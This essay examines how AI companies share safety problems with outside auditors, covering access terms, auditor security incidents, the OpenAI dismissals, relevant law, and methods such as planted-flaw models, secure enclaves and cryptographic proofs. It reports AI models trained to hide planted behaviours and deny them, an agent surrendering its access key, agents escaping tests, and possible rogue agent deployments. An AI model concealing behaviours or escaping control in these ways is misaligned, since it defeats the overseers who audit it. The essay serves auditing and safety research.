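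Watching evaluators while they work would probably add little protection and seriously hinder them, because employees are less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague who may report back.

Misuse is a stronger reason for caution. Auditors sometimes test models without their safeguards, including versions that will answer any harmful request. Someone who stole an auditor's login could use such a model to plan an attack. OpenAI says such access requires strict security. This risk is a reason to have auditors run those tests on the company's own computers, but it has little to do with what they may read or whom they may interview.

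According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also gets to approve individual members of many evaluation teams. Checking them for security risks is reasonable. Choosing which employees they can interview is harder to justify on security grounds, because evaluators have already promised confidentiality. A competitor would also learn very little from hearing an employee say that managers rushed a safety test.

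### How likely is an auditor to leak?

METR's record is the best evidence of whether outsiders can keep an AI company's secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that it considered near misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server. A fault in an AI-written program silently turned off the login check and left the server open to anyone for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its access key, which the agent gave. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing, and because a model developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived.

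In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, a flaw in a public METR website exposed unpublished test data. Some of the data came from models with restricted access and should not have been in the site's database. METR had taken the faulty feature offline after the warning, but restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which paid a reward.

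METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw or read anything private. The researcher whose key the first attacker stole had no access to sensitive material, because METR keeps it behind internal barriers. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public websites to a separate system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* repeats METR's account.

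These incidents justify some caution. METR holds information from several AI companies, so a single break-in could expose information from all of them, much as one theft exposed the NSA's attack tools. The hackers may have chosen METR because it had access to models they wanted. But neither incident involved an auditor giving secrets away, and better computer security would have prevented both.

It is also unclear whether AI companies are much safer. In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations.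 Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

No auditors were involved in the case. Anthropic, like any large company, gives outside suppliers access to parts of its systems because their software is useful. The case shows that outside connections are a real danger, and an auditor's laptop would add another. But it also shows that companies accept such risks for ordinary business reasons, so the existence of a risk can't by itself justify keeping auditors out.

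At the leak rate used in the cipher illustration, Apollo's six researchers would add about a 0.2 percent chance of a leak over four months. If 200 employees know the same secrets, the chance that one of them leaks in that time is more than 6 percent. The 200 is a guess, and this rough calculation ignores stolen data. But each auditor would have to be more than thirty times as likely to leak as each employee for the two groups to pose the same risk.

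### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell which side's account is right.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal initially reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It said it had never dismissed anyone for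 raising safety concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It gave no further details, saying it usually keeps employment matters private.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

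According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said in the letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email. They also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's new model designs.

The accounts may be at least partly compatible. An employee whose job is to help auditors could easily give them a document that the employee considers necessary and the company considers secret. OpenAI might also have found something worse that it won't describe. A published summary by an independent lawyer would help settle the matter without revealing the information.

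Critics fear that the dismissals will discourage employees from talking to auditors, which could happen whichever account is right. Employees know that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but not exactly which rule the three broke, so the safest response is to say less. Wang wrote that the message to remaining employees was that working closely with outside safety groups could get them dismissed without explanation. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with such groups.

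Apollo's interview rules could make OpenAI employees more nervous about talking to its researchers. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches an Apollo researcher, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but an employee worried about the company would still have to let the company know that they wanted to talk.

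Suppose ten employees know about a flaw, and each has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it if they can speak freely to an auditor. The auditor would have a 97 percent chance of hearing about it. If only three of the ten are approved to speak to the auditor, that chance falls to 66 percent. If fear also reduces each person's chance of mentioning the flaw to 5 percent, the auditor's chance of hearing about it falls to 14 percent. In this invented example, a list that looks generous and a little caution among staff can together hide a problem that many people know about.

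The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI included METR among the evaluators it announced in November, but all three criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate for something Altman had already promised, he wrote, nobody had a good answer.

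### What the law requires

No law yet makes a company give auditors the access that Amodei and Altman promised. European Union law comes closest. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and request access to a model, including its source code. The company would not choose or pay these experts.

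The Commission's powers may be weaker for models that stay inside a company. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests from which AI agents escaped.

American state laws mostly require AI companies to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company can comply with either law without letting an auditor see its training records.

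Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which OpenAI's current agreements don't cover. How well they do this will depend largely on how much the auditors can insist on seeing.

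The law gives employees who talk to outside auditors little protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it, but it doesn't list outside auditors. An OpenAI researcher with a serious worry is therefore legally safer telling the attorney general than telling an auditor such as Apollo.

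California's attorney general may also see more than the auditors do. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of lost control over its AI systems, including the Hugging Face attack. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant internal documents, and a judge will decide which stay confidential.

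## Can a problem be shared without giving away the secret?

The contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic offer auditors are one way to give outsiders part of a secret. Organisations can also disguise the problem, replace it with a harmless copy or leave the checking to a computer. Some of these methods bring in solvers who never learn the secret, while others make the people who do learn it less likely to leak it.

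| Method | What stays hidden | What solvers lose | Effect on the trusted group | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary first, details under an agreement | Who is asking and why | Context | Widens it a lot | In use |
| Stand-in problem, a harmless or simplified version of the real one | The real system and its flaw | Certainty that an answer will carry over | Adds solvers outside it | In use |
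| Confidentiality rules for outsiders | Whatever the company doesn't clear for release | Freedom to consult colleagues | Widens it a little and lowers each person's leak risk | In use |
| Remote access | The model's parameters | Usually, any view inside the model | Widens it, but each person has less to leak | In use |
| Secure computing environment | The model and the test | Freedom to explore | Adds testers outside it | Tried on a small model |
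| Commitment or proof | The evidence | Nearly everything | None | In use for security flaws |

### Hiding the name and the details

A company that posts a problem on InnoCentive, a website that broadcasts scientific problems and offers rewards for solutions, first works with InnoCentive's staff to describe it in terms that outsiders can follow. InnoCentive emails its whole network, but people who respond see only a summary. To read the rest, they have to accept an agreement that covers confidentiality and the rights to any solution. Solvers and companies stay anonymous to each other, and solvers don't know who else is working on the problem.

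Solvers need protection too, since a company could read ten ideas, pay for none and use the best. InnoCentive's contracts forbid companies from using anything in a submission they reject. Lakhani and colleagues report that InnoCentive can enforce this by starting an audit of what a company's laboratories produce.

Hiding the company's name protects its plans more than the problem itself. A rival may learn that somebody wants a cheaper way to make a certain molecule, but not who wants it. The details still reach hundreds of strangers, and nobody can check whether they all keep their promise of secrecy.

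Anonymity also puts some solvers off. Pollok, Lüttgens and Piller (2019), in *Attracting solutions in crowdsourcing contests*, analysed 637 projects and found that solvers gave the most attention to problems moderately far from what the company already knew. They argue that a company writes a poor problem statement when it knows too little about the field. But high-status companies that gave their names attracted solvers however unfamiliar the problem was to the company. A famous company may therefore lose most by hiding its name when it knows little about the field, which is also when it most needs outsiders. The study measured attention, so it doesn't show whether anonymous companies received worse solutions.

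An AI company would get little protection from anonymity. So few organisations have frontier models that readers could quickly guess who was asking for help with one.

Removing the context works better when the core of the problem is a self-contained puzzle. In the early 1970s, GCHQ could have asked any university number theorist for a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo, without mentioning ciphers. A very good number theorist might have guessed the purpose, but that would have revealed less than sharing GCHQ's whole file.

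### A prize for an abstract problem

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to make an AI model report what it knows. ARC calls this "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show, and has learned that a certain plan would end with someone replacing the camera's picture with a convincing fake. If asked whether anything is wrong, the model could report the tampering, or it could give the answer that a person watching the fake would believe. Training the model on answers that people think are correct can't reliably separate these two behaviors, because both produce the same answers whenever people aren't fooled.

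Contestants could win a prize without solving this completely. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that ARC had to think of a new one. An especially promising idea could earn $50,000. When ARC published a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, and ARC was still working on ELK afterwards.

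Paying for partial progress suits a very hard problem, since few people will enter a contest that rewards only a full solution they don't expect to find. ARC's contest added solvers without risking exposure of a company's model or training methods, because the problem statement contained neither. But contestants had no real system to experiment on, so ARC's researchers judged ideas by whether they could think of a way to defeat them.

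### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers can deliberately give a model a flaw and release it for outsiders to experiment on freely. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, based on an openly available one. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and rarely admits to it. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it.

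Anyone can inspect these models' parameters, which almost no outsider can do with a company's newest model. In that respect, solvers may be better off with a stand-in than with black-box access to the company's own model.

Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent look for the hidden behaviours using various tools and make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool, which uses a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the flawed model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

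Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, on which the tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. On models trained on conversations and given the tougher training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who studied only the first type would have recommended a tool that barely works on the second, and nobody knows which type real flaws resemble more.

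Training a flaw into a model can also leave traces that make the flaw too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity on unrelated text before and after such training. The difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking produced words about cooking. An AI agent that could see these traces was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only ask questions. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the planted material less well.

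### When do the results carry over?

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests one method on both planted and natural flaws. The method is to train a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small, random share of its parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour faster than one that doesn't.

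The technique worked on seven AuditBench models and on five models that the researchers had built themselves, which ten other techniques couldn't tell apart from harmless versions. The researchers then tried it on two ordinary open models with flaws that nobody had planted. One of them, from the Qwen family, sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. With only 5 percent of the numbers allowed to change, training had 64 percent of its full effect on this behaviour. It had no effect on angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model.

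The method carried over to both natural cases, but there were only two, and the models were much smaller than frontier models. The researchers also knew which flaws they were looking for, whereas an auditor who hasn't thought of the right behaviour wouldn't know which examples to use.

A company can test each result privately on the real model, so it doesn't need to know in advance which ones will carry over. If each of five unrelated proposals has a 20 percent chance of working there, the chance that at least one works is 67 percent. Testing is easiest for methods of finding flaws, because the company can check whether a method detects the fault it already knows about. With a proposed fix, the company may not be able to tell whether the fault is gone or the model has become better at hiding it.

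Releasing a stand-in may also reveal what worries the company. Hiding the real concern among decoys would help, and a collection with 14 different behaviours could hide it quite well. But solvers would then spend much of their time on the decoys.

Stand-ins are less useful for the broken cipher, because attackers could learn most of what they need from a simplified cipher with the same weakness. By contrast, the problem that models can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere is already public, and the secret is how it arises in one company's model.

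### Letting outsiders in under rules

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff call the developer "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows who it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

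Some of the rules cover leaks that an honest person might not notice. Saying that METR does not have access to a certain model can reveal which ones it does have access to. So can saying that no company is close to a particular capability, or betting on a public forecasting site. METR also warns staff about the names of calendar events, which appear on the displays outside its meeting rooms.

These rules should make each person less likely to leak, although METR hasn't published the log that might let others measure the effect. They also limit what a thief can reach, as they did when an attacker stole a METR researcher's access key in March 2026. But as with any compartmentalisation, a colleague who might recognise the problem never hears about it.

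METR also tried a new way of publishing what it learns in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential facts METR could reveal. METR then wrote a public report about all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve the report.

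A statement at the top tells readers that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This safeguard takes little effort and is useful because readers learn whether the cuts matter without learning what METR cut. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its supporters, says the depth of access let METR set this limit on the risk without the caveats in its earlier work.

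But METR alone judged which cuts were important, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting evidence was cut without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible or very relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

Any company could also have withdrawn before it approved the release of its information, without METR disclosing that it had left. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and left. If the worst company is the most likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. A public list of participants at the start would fix this, though fewer companies might then agree to join.

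The method works better for warning people about a problem than for recruiting people to solve it. An outside researcher would learn from the report that the risk exists, but little about the training that produced it.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Most auditors use a model remotely, on computers the company controls, so they never have a copy to lose. But the company can usually see everything they type. If their test questions end up in the company's training data, even by accident, the next model may do well only because it has seen them. Independent checking is also difficult for companies. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly when it depends on trade secrets or on equipment the company can't securely share.

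A secure enclave lets an auditor test a company's model while both sides keep their secrets. It is a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret number built in at the factory. The company and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. Then the company sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

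*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first use of this method to test one organisation's private model with another's private questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions on subjects such as weapons and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only an old public model and five rows of data.

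AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire against them. Here Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that checked the chip's signature. Some of its code was also too difficult to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a more suspicious auditor would want someone else to run the computers.

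Encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took much more effort. That effort should fall as organisations reuse the same contracts and software.

Testing the largest models this way is still a proposal, because they need many chips working together. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure outside testing was one to four years away. The Gemini test took place 17 months later and used a single chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could also prove a company had run particular tests at regular intervals during training.

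Enclaves are good for checking an answer when everybody has agreed on the question, but they are much less useful for solving a problem, which usually requires exploring, noticing something odd and changing approach.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A cryptographic commitment fixes a claim now so that people can check it later. The owner of a secret document runs it through a scrambling function and publishes the resulting short fingerprint. When the owner releases the document, anyone can scramble it again and confirm that it hasn't changed. If the text is easy to guess, the owner should add a long random number before scrambling it. Otherwise people can test guesses against the fingerprint, as somebody probably did with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper.

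Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when its Claude Mythos Preview model had found many software flaws. Over 99 percent of the flaws still had no fix, so the company described only a small fraction of them, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

An AI company could commit to its own description of an alignment problem in the same way. That wouldn't help anyone solve the problem, but it would stop the company from later changing its account of what it knew and when. The company could still cheat by committing to several contradictory descriptions and revealing only the most flattering one. To prevent this, it could give an auditor a copy of everything it commits to.

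A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing why. In March 2026 Google announced a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things. It published the size of the calculation and a proof that it had a design of that size, but kept the design secret. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this lets outsiders verify the claim without learning how to carry out the attack.

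Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's software to forge a proof of an even better design that it didn't have (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood.

The design didn't stay secret for long either. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported in early June that outsiders had matched and then beaten it. Knowing that a design of that size existed may have helped them, since it gave them a target they knew was possible. Craig Gidney, one of Google's researchers, hadn't expected the design to stay secret through the year. He calls secrets "contagious" because protecting this design would have meant also hiding improvements to its adders and multipliers, which many harmless designs use too.

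Zero-knowledge proofs also need a claim that a computer can check. The size of a calculation qualifies, but "this model is aligned" doesn't.

### Two methods for one AI safety problem

Suppose a company's newest model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, and 100 employees know about it. With the numbers from the cipher illustration, they have a 50 percent chance of solving the problem first.

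The company could release a stand-in model with a similar planted fault and attract 1,000 outside researchers. By the same formula, they would solve the stand-in at a rate of 0.63 per year, but only some of their solutions would work on the real model. The release might also give rivals a hint, so suppose the rate of rediscovery rises from 0.1 to 0.12.

Alternatively, the company could admit 30 outsiders to the trusted group and show them everything. Strict rules make each of them half as likely to leak as an employee. Because they come from different fields, we can assume that their ideas don't overlap with the employees' and that they add 0.11 to the solution rate.

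| Plan | Solution rate per year | Leaks, rediscovery and accidents per year | Chance of solving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Stand-in, 10% of solutions carry over | 0.26 | 0.22 | 54% |
| Stand-in, 20% carry over | 0.33 | 0.22 | 60% |
| Stand-in, 50% carry over | 0.52 | 0.22 | 70% |
| 30 outsiders under rules | 0.31 | 0.215 | 59% |
| Both, 20% carry over | 0.44 | 0.235 | 65% |

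The stand-in is the better choice if more than about 18 percent of the solutions found for it also work on the original. That is plausible if the company knows what caused the fault and can reproduce it in a small model. If it doesn't know the cause, it can copy only the symptoms, and a solution that works on the copy may not work on the original. In that case, it should start with the 30 outsiders, who can study the real training records. If they find the cause, the company can build a much better stand-in for everyone else.
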